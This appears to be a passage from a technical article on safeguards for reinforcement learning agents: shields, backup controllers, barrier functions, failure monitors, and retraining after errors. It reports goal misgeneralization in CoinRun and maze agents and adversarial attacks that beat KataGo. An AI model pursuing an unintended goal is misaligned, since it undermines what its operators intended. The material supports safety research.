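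One of their comparisons of these designs used a simulated drone delivery with a crash limit of 20 percent. Without a shield, an agent that ignored safety had a 24 percent chance of crashing. A variant of the δ-shield blocked none of its choices, so the risk stayed at 24 percent. The shield that tolerates no risk reduced the crash risk to zero but allowed only 21 percent of the choices. The shield built from the log allowed 66 percent and kept the risk at exactly 20 percent. It can also grow during operation, when it blocks each new risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run onwards. Even the slowest design managed about 700 checks per second.

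*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already proved a safety guarantee for agents that choose among the actions its shield allows, and shown that the best of these agents earn nearly as much reward as the safety limit permits. Both results assume that the probabilities in the model are correct. Heck and colleagues assume that the engineer knows the model completely, but an operator with 20 recorded wet crossings does not.

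### Backup controllers

Another design uses a second controller that is simple enough to trust, instead of a list of safe actions. The learned policy controls the system as long as the backup could still keep it safe, and the backup takes over just before it would lose that ability. Engineers often call this arrangement Simplex, the computer scientist Lui Sha's name for his version. In aviation, they call it runtime assurance.

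Take a car that approaches a stationary obstacle on a dry road at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. The policy can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². The backup only brakes, at 6 m/s², and a small program decides every 0.1 seconds which of the two is in control. From 15 m/s, the car needs 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres to stop. But the backup can't wait until the gap has shrunk to 18.75 metres, because the policy might accelerate until the next check. Shperberg, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Rule-Based Shield*, cite a formula that covers this case. It comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe driving by Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance technology. For a stationary obstacle it reduces to

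d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b,

where v is the speed, ρ the time until the next check, a the greatest acceleration and b the braking. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before the next check, which is 1.5 + 0.01 metres. By then it may be going 15.2 m/s, and it needs another 19.25 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over at a gap of about 20.8 metres. If the program checked only once a second, the figure would be about 40 metres.

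If the obstacle is another car, the formula subtracts that car's stopping distance. A car ahead travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at no more than 8 m/s² covers at least 6.25 metres before stopping, so a gap of 14.5 metres is enough.

This calculation depends on the policy only through the most it can do in a tenth of a second. The right gap would still be 20.8 metres if the policy were a network of any size or a random number generator. An engineer certifying the car has to check the brakes, the distance sensor, the speedometer and one line of arithmetic. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, likewise argues for backup controllers on the grounds that a simple controller is much easier to verify than a learned policy.

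The car's task is easy because a stationary car is safe. For other machines, the engineer has to find a set of states in which the backup can keep the system indefinitely despite disturbances. For a cart balancing a pole, this might be the set of nearly upright positions with little movement. Goodall calls a state recoverable if, after the policy's next action, the backup can return the system to that set within a certain number of steps, with the system staying in the safe region throughout. The policy stays in control in recoverable states, and the backup acts in all others.

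This test requires a prediction, which Goodall's method makes with a model learned from data during training. The model predicts each future state as a region, which is wider where data are scarce. The program checks that all these regions lie within the safe limits and that the last one lies within a set of states that the backup can keep the system inside. The guarantee is probabilistic. If the chance of an error is at most one in 10,000 at each step, it is at most 10 percent over 1,000 steps.

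In ten simulated tasks, agents with this safeguard had no violations by the end of training, although some occurred early on, while the model was still inaccurate. In the most complicated task, making a one-legged robot hop forward without falling, the backup intervened at all 1,000 steps. The robot stayed upright, but the learned policy never acted. A backup controller preserves the agent's usefulness only if it can rescue the system from the states the agent works in, and Goodall describes finding large enough sets of recoverable states for complex machines as an open problem.

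### Control barrier functions

The backup in the car does nothing until the gap shrinks to 20.8 metres, and then it brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function can intervene earlier and more gently, changing the agent's action by as little as possible.

The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive as long as the system is safe and can remain so. For the car, this can be the gap minus the stopping distance:

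h = d − v²/2b.

The safeguard requires that h never fall faster than the rate αh, where α is a constant the engineer sets. The closer the car is to the limit, the more slowly it may approach. If h starts positive and always meets this condition, it can shrink towards zero but can't become negative.

The gap closes at the rate v, and the stopping distance grows by va/b per second when the car accelerates at a. The condition is therefore

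−v − va/b ≥ −αh, which gives a ≤ b(αh/v − 1).

Let α be 1 per second, and suppose the agent commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². At a gap of 40 metres, h is 40 − 18.75 = 21.25 metres. The limit is 6 × (21.25/15 − 1) = 2.5 m/s², so the safeguard leaves the command unchanged. At 30 metres, h is 11.25 metres and the limit is −1.5 m/s². The safeguard changes the command to −1.5 m/s², the permitted value closest to the agent's command, and the car slows gently. The table compares the two safeguards at several gaps for a car going 15 m/s.

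| Gap | The agent's command | With the backup controller | With the barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² |
| 30 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | −1.5 m/s² |
| 25 m | +2 m/s² | +2 m/s² | −3.5 m/s² |
| 20 m | +2 m/s² | −6 m/s² | −5.5 m/s² |

As long as h is positive, the limit never falls below −6 m/s², so the brakes can always meet it. With a poorly chosen h, however, the condition might require more braking than the car can deliver. The constant α determines how early the safeguard acts. If α is 2 per second, the limit at 30 metres is +3 m/s², and the safeguard allows the agent's command. The formula assumes continuous control, so a program that checks ten times a second needs a small extra margin.

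For a machine with several controls, such as steering and brakes, the program looks for the combination closest to the agent's command among those that meet the condition. Jin and colleagues call this projection, and distinguish it from replacement, which can use any safe action. The closest action is not necessarily the best one for the task, and they cite a benchmark in which replacement performed better.

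*ShieldNN* (2020) tested a filter that corrects the commands of a learned driving policy in a realistic simulator with obstacles on the road. One agent with the filter collided three times in 60,000 episodes. The researchers had proved that the filter was safe for a simplified model of how a car moves, and they attribute the collisions to differences between that model and the simulator's car. Whether safeguards hold in practice depends partly on how much such differences matter outside a simulator.

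### Rules from recorded mistakes

Shields, backups and barrier functions all depend on someone foreseeing the danger. Shperberg and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this completely for a task as varied as driving. In one of their simulations, two other cars collided at an intersection, and the impact pushed one of them into the path of the agent's car, which hit it. Mobileye's rules did not prevent this because they don't account for how a collision changes a vehicle's motion. Shperberg and colleagues therefore build their safeguard from the accidents themselves.

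The starting point was ShieldPPO, a method from *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022). PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm. When an action leads to a catastrophe, ShieldPPO stores the action and the state in which the agent took it, then blocks that action whenever the state recurs. This works if there are few states. On a road, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the agent almost never encounters the same state twice, and in the driving simulation the stored list had no effect. A version with a network that learned to recognise similar mistakes did better in most scenarios but offered no guarantee.

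In the rule-based successor, training pauses after each collision and an expert receives the recorded trajectory and a video. The expert identifies the action that caused the collision and writes one or more short rules that forbid it and similar actions. From then on, the program checks every action against all the rules and masks those that break one. Under one rule, a car may not speed up behind another in the same lane if the two would then collide should the front car brake immediately and the rear car start braking one step later.

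Shperberg and colleagues tried this in six simulated driving scenarios, including merging, turning left and driving on a two-way road. The agent could speed up or slow down by 5 m/s, change lanes to either side, or carry on. The expert needed 28 different rules across five training runs, with 24 to 26 in each run. The expert added most of them in the first 40,000 steps and about four more per run later, for rarer accidents. The agents' collision rate quickly fell almost to zero, and they earned more reward than agents without the rules.

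Agents in a fleet can share one list of rules. When ten agents did this, they made almost ten times fewer mistakes in total than when each kept its own list, because a mistake by one agent produced a rule for all. For an operator with forty delivery robots, sharing rules may be the safeguard's most attractive feature.

The guarantee is narrower than a shield's. The agent won't repeat a mistake of the same kind if the expert has correctly identified the cause and written a rule that covers it. A new kind of accident has to happen once before anyone writes a rule against it. That is acceptable in a simulator, and perhaps for a robot that drops a parcel, but not for a car that hits a pedestrian. Operators of dangerous machines can write their rules after simulated accidents and near misses, as long as the simulator produces the kinds of accidents that happen in real use.

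The expert in this experiment was one of the paper's researchers, who knew the simulator well and had exact positions and speeds for the ten nearest vehicles. Human experts may also write rules that forbid safe actions. The method's formal definition excludes such rules, but in practice the method tolerates them. Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. In those cases the program picked an action at random, and Shperberg and colleagues leave the question of which bad outcome a vehicle should prefer to future work.

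### What each safeguard must know

The guarantees differ mostly because the engineers start with different knowledge.

| Safeguard | What its designer must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Shield without risk | Everything the environment might do, at least roughly | The agent never breaks the rule, if the model leaves nothing out |
| Probabilistic shield | How likely each outcome of each action is | A limit on the risk of each action; a limit on the total only in special designs |
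| Backup controller | A set of states that the backup can hold, and a prediction of the next few moments | The backup can always bring the system back, or can do so with a stated probability |
| Control barrier function | Equations of motion, and a suitable h | h stays positive, if the equations are right and the controls are strong enough |
| Rules from mistakes | The cause of each recorded accident | No repetition of the same kind of accident, if the rule covers it |

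A designer who knows only the limits of what can happen, such as the greatest inflow into a tank, can build a shield that rules out risk within those limits, but not a probabilistic shield, which requires knowing how likely each outcome is. A backup controller or a barrier function suits a car because its equations of motion are simple and a stationary vehicle is usually safe. Both methods require a value for the car's maximum braking deceleration, which depends on the road surface; 6 m/s² is a value for a dry road.

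The delivery robot's operator has less to work with, only a log in which most of the slips happened on steep wet ramps. That is enough to derive a rule from the recorded mistakes, such as limiting the robot to 0.5 m/s on any steep ramp when its wheels register poor grip. The rule may prevent most of the slips without stopping deliveries if they were caused by driving too fast. If the robot slips at any speed, the rule won't help, and the operator will see that within the next few crossings.

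For a stronger guarantee, the operator needs measurements. A tester with a hose can measure how quickly the robot stops on a wet slope from various speeds, and the worst results could go into a backup controller or a barrier function like the car's. The tests may show that the robot can't hold its position on the steepest ramps when they are wet. No action on those ramps is then safe, so the winning states end at the foot of the slope, and a correctly computed shield would stop the robot there every time it rained, just as a restriction would.

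## The case for correcting the agent itself

A restriction or a shield can keep a delivery robot off wet ramps, but the robot still can't climb them. Many machine learning researchers and developers therefore regard both as temporary measures that give the operator time to correct the policy. Once the robot can climb wet ramps, nobody has to recognise them in time or rely on a fallback. The operator also regains the 15 good deliveries per thousand trips lost by closing the ramps.

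Temporary measures also accumulate. A robot with a rule for wet ramps may later need rules for gravel, fallen leaves and loose paving. Each rule needs a measurement and a threshold, prevents some deliveries, and can conflict with the others. If one rule forbids stopping on a slope and another forbids driving while the wheels slip, a robot that starts to slip halfway up has no permitted action. Shperberg and colleagues encountered such situations in their driving simulations.

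Situations where an agent is known to err also provide the operator's best training data. Most of the robot's failures happen on its few wet crossings, so the policy has little left to learn from its other trips. Closing the ramps therefore deprives the operator of training data as well as evidence of how the robot would perform there.

### From a logged failure to a new policy

Developers typically correct a policy in several steps, any of which can go wrong. They collect failures, generate variants of them in a simulator and retrain the policy on those variants. They then test it on variants it has not trained on and check that it has not become worse at anything else.

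A log contains only failures that have already happened. If all five slips were on concrete, developers can't learn from the log how the agent handles wet metal. They can, however, provoke further failures. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Failure-Aware RL* with a robot arm that pushes objects around. In simulation, they added random noise to the arm's actions and recorded what went wrong. They also steered the real arm by remote control into failures it was likely to meet when working alone. Remote control is quick, but it produces only the failures that the person steering can foresee.

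The training variants must differ in the feature that causes the error, and developers may not know which feature that is. In one experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 runs. Training had varied the line's position as widely as the maze allowed, but this could not show whether the agent was following the line's colour or its shape.

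Retraining corrects an error more strongly when difficult cases make up a larger share of practice. If wet ramps make up 2 percent of practice trips and the robot slips on a quarter of them, it loses only 0.5 percent of its deliveries to slips. At a share of 30 percent, it would lose 7.5 percent, so training would do much more to reduce slipping. But a larger share leaves less practice for everything else. When Tseng and colleagues retrained the Go program KataGo, it played 18 percent of its games against an attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

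A test on new variants is only as reliable as the program that generates them. If the simulated ramps have more grip than real ones, the robot can pass every test and still slip on a real ramp when it rains.

The check for new errors is easy to neglect because these errors may be rare. Suppose retraining reduces slips on wet ramps from one in four crossings to one in 20, but raises the failure rate on all other trips from one in 1,000 to one in 200. In 1,000 trips, 20 of them over wet ramps, the ramps now cause about one failure instead of five, but the other trips cause about five instead of one, so the total is still about six. The operator may not notice the new failures, because a test of 200 trips that avoid wet ramps would have more than a one in three chance of including none.

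### Moving the coin

The CoinRun experiment, in which the agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, tested a correction under nearly ideal conditions. The game can generate as many levels as needed (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018), and a programmer can put the coin anywhere in them.

An agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so it is hard to count how often the agent ignored a moved coin. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, while a crude program that only moved right and jumped at random collected it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent's small lead may just reflect its skill at dodging monsters and lava. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports that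 making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's reward, which supports this reading. So the agent missed the coin in about four levels out of ten, and apparently got it by luck in most of the others.

The original researchers also tested whether the agent had learned to head for the wall at the end of the level or just to move right. They made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

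They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) is an earlier account of this experiment and includes a chart of the results. A commenter, adamShimi, read from the chart that 2 percent cut the failure to about a third. He also noticed that agents trained with more random coins died or got stuck more often, which is the kind of new error that a developer has to check for.

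These agents trained with moved coins from the start, so the experiment shows how to prevent the fault. Removing it from a policy that already has it may be harder. How much variety is needed also depends on the task. A little was enough in CoinRun, but in a maze where the agent had to find cheese near the top right corner, it kept relying on the location until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region.

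All of these agents received a reward when they reached the coin in its new place. Armstrong and colleagues, some of whom work for the company Aligned AI, tried to correct an agent by having it explore 50 levels with moved coins and no reward. The company's program compared these levels with the earlier ones and produced two candidate goals, which roughly matched "reach the end" and "get the coin". A person can choose between the two by looking at one picture of each. After some further training with "get the coin" as its goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. An agent that pursued both goals, so that no one had to choose, collected it in 65.42 percent. The method improved the agent but did not fully correct it, and because the method is proprietary, outsiders can't easily check whether it works beyond this one game.

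### How many examples a correction needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain mathematically why a few examples may not be enough. Call a level revealing if an agent that pursues the wrong goal can lose reward there. Let α be the share of revealing levels in training, and scale the rewards so that no level is worth more than 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, only one within some margin ε of it. If

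α ≤ ε,

the faulty policy lies within that margin, and training may settle on it. With a margin of 0.03, for example, a 2 percent share of revealing levels would guarantee nothing.

Developers can raise α by hand if they know which levels are revealing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a method for developers who don't. It scores each level by the agent's regret,

regret = best achievable reward in the level − the agent's reward in the level,

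and trains the agent mostly on levels where its regret is high. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese has moved, so these levels become more common in training. If training could bring the regret in every possible level below ε, then no change in the mix of levels could cost the agent more than ε.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. Ordinary training needed about 10 percent of levels to be revealing in two of the games and about 1 percent in the third. In one of the two harder games, every version of the regret method succeeded with 1 percent. A version that edits levels could succeed even when none of the original training levels were revealing, if its edits could create revealing ones.

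The method can also do worse than ordinary training, as one version did in the game with keys and chests. That version estimated the best achievable reward from the highest score the agent had ever reached in a level. The agent rarely scored well in the revealing levels, so its estimated regret there was too low. The method also assumes that developers can train the agent in revealing levels and that the reward is correct in those levels. The robot's developers would need a simulator that can produce wet ramps with realistic grip, which may be the hardest part of the correction.

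### Retraining against an opponent

Retraining seemed the obvious remedy for KataGo's weakness to the ring attack. Its developer had advantages that a robotics company lacks. The rules of Go are exact, so practice games are perfectly realistic, and the attack was so simple that people could explain the defence to a beginner. More look-ahead search did not remove the weakness, since Wang and colleagues could beat KataGo even when it used up to ten million search steps per move.

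The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacking program, which it had been retrained to resist. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the retrained network, using 8 percent as much computing as the defence had used. The attacker's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent with only a slightly different strategy.

They also tried a more systematic defence. Over nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. After each round, KataGo beat the attacker it had just faced more than 95 percent of the time, given enough search. It also kept beating the earlier attackers, because its training data still included games against them. But new attackers could still beat it. In another experiment, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the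 weakness came from the type KataGo uses.

The table gives the attackers' win rates. More search steps make the defending program stronger, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 steps per move.

| Defending program | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no retraining | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, retrained on ring positions | Adapted ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
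| KataGo, December 2023, retrained for longer | Ring attack, adapted again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with further attacks added to its training | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
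| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer, no retraining | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining helped. Attackers needed more computation to beat the program with nine rounds of practice, and one attacker hardly ever won once that program searched further ahead. But for a human player, the new rings differ only subtly from the old ones and are no harder to defend against. The networks had apparently learned to handle the rings they had encountered, but not the general idea, which an amateur picks up quickly.

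The cause is also uncertain, though self-play training is the main suspect because the vision transformer's defeats ruled out KataGo's type of network. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work, because defending against any single fixed attack takes little computing. But finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defence in their nine rounds. The win rates are for programs from 2022 to 2024, and later versions of KataGo may resist attacks better.

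### Retraining a robot without breaking things

Retraining a physical robot can itself cause accidents. To discover better actions, a reinforcement learning agent has to try some that it would not normally choose, and a robot arm that does so may smash a vase or push an object out of reach. Li and colleagues therefore put a safeguard around their arm while it learned. Before each action, a learned model predicts what would happen over the next few steps if the arm's policy continued, and calculates

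risk = p₀ + γp₁ + γ²p₂ + … + γᴴp_H,

where pᵢ is the predicted chance of a failure i steps ahead, H is the number of steps the model looks ahead, and γ gives later failures less weight. If the risk exceeds a threshold, a second policy takes over and steers the arm away from danger. This second policy learned from demonstrations of how to get out of near-failures. The main policy goes on learning from what happens, including the steps where the second policy acted.

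The real arm had three tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven turf while keeping it on the field. A person needed 30 to 60 minutes per task to record the demonstrations. Over 50 practice episodes per task, the arm with the safeguard had 73.1 percent fewer failures requiring a person to step in than an arm without it. In simulation, where practice lasted a million steps, the reduction averaged 43.6 percent, but about 900 to 3,400 episodes per task still ended in failure.

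The paper also reports an average performance gain of 11.3 percent. Its scores for each task show that this is the gain of the arm with the safeguard over its own performance before retraining. By the same measure, the arm without the safeguard improved by about 15 percent, although it started from lower scores. The arm with the safeguard finished ahead in two of the three tasks and slightly behind in the other. With so few episodes and such variable scores, it is fair to conclude only that the safeguard prevented many accidents without obviously impairing learning.

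*Failure-Aware RL* gives less evidence on whether retraining on failures removes a known error. The recorded failures were used to train the model that predicts danger, while the main policy learned from successful demonstrations and from practice. The failure counts also come from practice with the safeguard on, so they do not show how often the retrained policy would fail without it. For an operator, the study mainly supports keeping a safeguard in place while correcting the agent.

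### When a correction is likely to generalise

A correction is most likely to work in new cases if developers know what causes the error and can generate variants that expose it. In CoinRun, the researchers had tested their explanation of the fault, and every level with a moved coin penalised the agent for following the wrong rule. KataGo's developer could produce ring positions, but without knowing why the network misjudged them, he could not tell which other positions it would misjudge.

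An opponent makes a partial correction much less valuable. Suppose retraining fixes 95 percent of the wet-ramp conditions in which the robot slips, and all of these conditions are about equally common. If only rain wets the ramps, slips fall by about 95 percent. But a thief who wants the parcels could wet one ramp after another until the robot slipped, and then use that ramp every time.

If thieves are not a concern, the operator's chance of fixing the robot by retraining depends mostly on the results of the hose tests. If the robot slips because it accelerates too hard on surfaces it rarely trained on, and the simulator reproduces the grip measured on real ramps, retraining will probably also work on wet ramps that nobody tested. If the slips have no clear pattern, more practice on the five logged cases may fix only those five. In either case, the operator should keep the ramps closed until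 the retrained robot has climbed real wet ramps that were not used in its training.

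## Whether the dangerous situations can be recognised in time

Closing wet ramps works only if the dispatcher can tell which ramps are wet before a robot reaches them. A safeguard on the robot also has to recognise danger, and has less time to do it. Recognition can fail because nobody has described the situation, as with the loose gravel missing from the robot's domain entry. It can also fail because the instruments miss a situation that the entry covers, as when a sprinkler soaks a ramp but the rain gauge stays dry, or because they detect it too late, when the wheels are already sliding.

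Each of these failures needs its own remedy. Testing can reveal dangerous situations that no one has described, and a better sensor can supply a missing observation. A system that recognises danger too late needs an earlier sign or a faster fallback. These remedies don't help if the system detects the danger and goes ahead anyway, as one of Waymo's robotaxis did at a flooded road.

### Finding the situations before deployment

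A tester can search for failures instead of waiting for them, as Uesato and colleagues did with their humanoid. STARLA, an earlier program by Zolfagharian and colleagues, also tests reinforcement learning agents by search. But a search only produces a list of failed runs, and somebody still has to work out what the failures have in common.

Testers can also start from conditions they can already name. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues proposed predictive red teaming, which aims to find out, without putting a robot at risk, what will make its policy fail. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms that act on camera images and a written instruction such as "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl". They added a soft toy or a marker pen to the scene, changed the background, or reworded the instruction without changing its meaning, and then ran the policy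 again.

In the training data for one simulated arm, 18 percent of runs in ordinary scenes failed, compared with 44 percent of runs with changes. The researchers had filtered out near-duplicates, so these shares are only a rough guide. A failure found this way comes with a description, such as "extra objects near the bowl". But somebody has to think of the change first, and Rajaprakash's team acknowledges that its changes cover only some possible ones.

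Inspecting the network can reveal dangerous situations that a designer might not think to list. Researchers traced step by step how the CoinRun agent failed particular levels. Its network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current image alone. In one level, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the player was in mid-air. The agent steered too far to the right, and the buzzsaw came back into view too late to avoid a collision. A designer listing the game's hazards would include buzzsaws and enemies, but perhaps not a buzzsaw behind an enemy. In another level, the platform where the player was about to land moved out of view below the bottom of the image.

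The researchers also looked for steps that turned out much better or worse than the network had estimated, and found objects that it had misperceived. It mistook a background shape for a coin and, once, the player's own grey-blue figure for a buzzsaw. The second mistake lowered its estimate of success from 94 to 85 percent for a single step, too briefly to affect the agent's play.

The researchers tested their interpretation of the network by altering the weights that seemed to detect enemies moving left. Over 10,000 levels, deaths from these enemies rose from 0.16 to 4.69 percent. Deaths from enemies moving right rose only from 0.12 to 0.97 percent, and some of these extra deaths may have occurred because enemies can turn round. Other failures hardly changed. As with the buzzsaw edit, the researchers' interpretation had allowed them to predict correctly which hazard would become more dangerous.

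Inspection may work worst on the agents most likely to err. When the same researchers trained agents on 100 different levels, the agents completed fewer than two thirds of new levels, and the researchers could make sense of between 4 and 53 percent of the network features they rated. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed 99 percent of new levels, and the researchers could make sense of 70 to 96 percent of the rated features. The ratings were subjective, and the researchers call the link between varied training and readable networks highly unproven. If the link holds, it will also be hard to inspect how a robot perceives wet ramps when it has encountered few of them in training.

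### Predicting an error from the agent's own estimates

Zolfagharian and colleagues built SMARLA, a monitor that works while the agent is operating. It requires recordings of the agent's runs, labelled by whether they ended in a safety violation, but no description of the dangerous situation. It is designed for agents that learn Q-values. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. The agent picks the action with the highest Q-value.

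SMARLA first sorts the recorded states into groups. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same group if

⌈Q(s₁, a) / d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a) / d⌉ for every action a,

where d is a width that the engineer chooses and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Suppose d is 0.2 and a car can only brake or accelerate. A state with Q-values of 3.07 and 2.91 gives the numbers 16 and 15. So does a state with 3.15 and 2.85, and the program treats the two as the same. In a driving simulation, this reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups.

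The program then turns each recorded run into a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every group that the agent visited. A random forest learns from these rows and their outcomes which groups tend to occur in runs that end badly. It is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the runs. In operation, SMARLA updates the current run's row after every step and averages the trees' estimates of the probability of a violation. The spread of these estimates gives a margin of error, and SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of the margin reaches 50 percent. Each prediction takes a few milliseconds.

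The researchers tested SMARLA on three simulated agents. One balances a pole on a cart and must not let the cart run off its track. Another rocks an underpowered car back and forth to climb a hill and must not let it cross the left edge of the valley. The third drives on a three-lane highway and must not hit other cars. Each agent made 1,000 new runs.

| Agent | Violations caught | False alarms | Average warning | Shortest warning |
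|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps | 67 steps |
| Car in the valley | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps | 57 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps | 1 step |

The highway test is the closest to practical use, and its results are much worse. SMARLA missed about a third of the collisions. It raised a false alarm in only about one in 20 safe runs, but safe runs were so common that more than half of all its alarms were false. Its warnings came an average of only three steps before a collision. If a step represented one second, a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² would need five steps to stop. Slowing down or changing lanes might still prevent some of the collisions.

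An engineer can get earlier warnings by accepting more false alarms. For the cart, waiting to warn until even the lower end of the margin reached 50 percent eliminated all 11 false alarms but cut the shortest warning from 67 steps to 8.

SMARLA also misses some of the differences that the agent misses, because it groups together states that the agent rates the same. If the delivery robot can't distinguish wet concrete from dry, its Q-values won't differ either, and the monitor probably won't raise an alarm until the wheels begin to slip. A new situation can also produce a group that never occurred in the recordings. An operator can either stop the agent whenever this happens or ignore the new group and rely on the others. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored new groups, which worked in their tests because few appeared. On an unfamiliar surface, stopping would be more cautious.

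### Monitors for robot arms

Several recent monitors are designed for robot arms that act on camera images. The policies in these studies learned mainly from human demonstrations rather than from rewards, but the monitors use images, planned actions or activity inside the network, which can also be available with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

Sentinel, which Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, presents, runs two detectors in parallel. One looks for erratic behaviour. The policy plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first few and plans again, so consecutive plans overlap. If one plan passes an obstacle on the left and the next passes it on the right, the robot may hit it. Two single plans can differ by chance, however, so the detector draws a whole batch each time and measures the distance D between the two batches where they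 overlap. It adds up these distances over the run,

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₜ,

and raises an alarm when η exceeds a threshold.

The other detector is for robots that steadily do the wrong thing, such as stalling or putting an object in the wrong place. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. One such model, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is fast enough for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something.

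In simulated tests where most failures were of the steady kind, the erratic-behaviour detector alone caught 44 percent, and the two detectors together caught 93 percent. On a real robot that pushed a chair, the two together caught all 10 failures and raised one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With only 10 failures, the true detection rate could still be as low as 69 percent.

Agia also tested detectors that raise an alarm when a scene looks unfamiliar. In a simulated task with boxes of new sizes, the policy still closed the box in 41 percent of runs, and three of these detectors raised a false alarm in every one of those successful runs. Sentinel did so in about 10 percent of them. Knowing that a scene is unfamiliar is therefore a poor substitute for knowing where the agent errs. But Agia notes that Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them, so its alarm may come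 too late for a fallback to help.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) checks actions before the robot carries them out, to gain time. One network rates the risk in the current camera images. During training, its target score stays at 0 throughout a successful run and rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a failed one, so nobody has to mark when things went wrong. A second network takes a summary of the images, along with the policy's next actions (usually ten control steps), and predicts what the summary will be after those actions. The first network's scoring part then rates the risk in that prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

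The researchers measure balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Random guessing would score 0.5. ReAP averaged 0.80 both in four simulated settings and on three real tasks. Its scores on the real tasks ranged from 0.71 for folding cloth to 0.90 for stacking plates. In the simulated settings, the first alarm came on average 40 percent of the way through a failed run, with a missed failure counted as an alarm at the end.

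The second network's predictions depend on the planned actions. In one simulated setting, substituting actions from a different run lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67. Using both networks instead of the first alone moved the average first alarm from 45 to 33 percent of the way through the run. Adding a second alarm can never delay the first warning, but balanced accuracy also rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.77.

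SAFECAST, a monitor from Rajaprakash and colleagues, uses a small network to convert the policy's internal activity near its output into a risk score at each step. This design comes from an earlier monitor, SAFE. Rajaprakash and colleagues added runs with changed scenes and reworded instructions, both for training the monitor and for setting its threshold.

The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect monitor. On a real robot arm facing new objects, clutter and different lighting, the additions raised the score from 0.41 to 0.54 with one policy and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. However, more than half of these runs failed, so an alarm that sounded every time would have scored 0.73 with the first policy, higher than the improved monitor, and 0.77 with the second. The monitor's scores are averages over nine alarm settings,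 whereas an operator would pick the best one.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these monitors produces a risk score, and someone has to set the threshold above which the alarm sounds. For the robot arms, the researchers used conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the threshold from runs the monitor didn't learn from. Suppose the delivery robot makes 19 successful trips, and the operator sets the threshold at the highest risk score from any of them. If the next successful trip takes place under the same conditions, it is as likely as any of the others to have the highest score of all 20, so the chance of a false alarm on that trip is at most one in 20.

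In general, with n held-out successful runs and a threshold at the k-th highest score,

chance of a false alarm ≤ k / (n + 1).

Agia had only ten such runs for the chair-pushing robot. With ten, the lowest limit this method can guarantee is one in eleven, however good the monitor is. Liu and colleagues let the threshold vary during a run, because risk scores can rise and fall even when all goes well.

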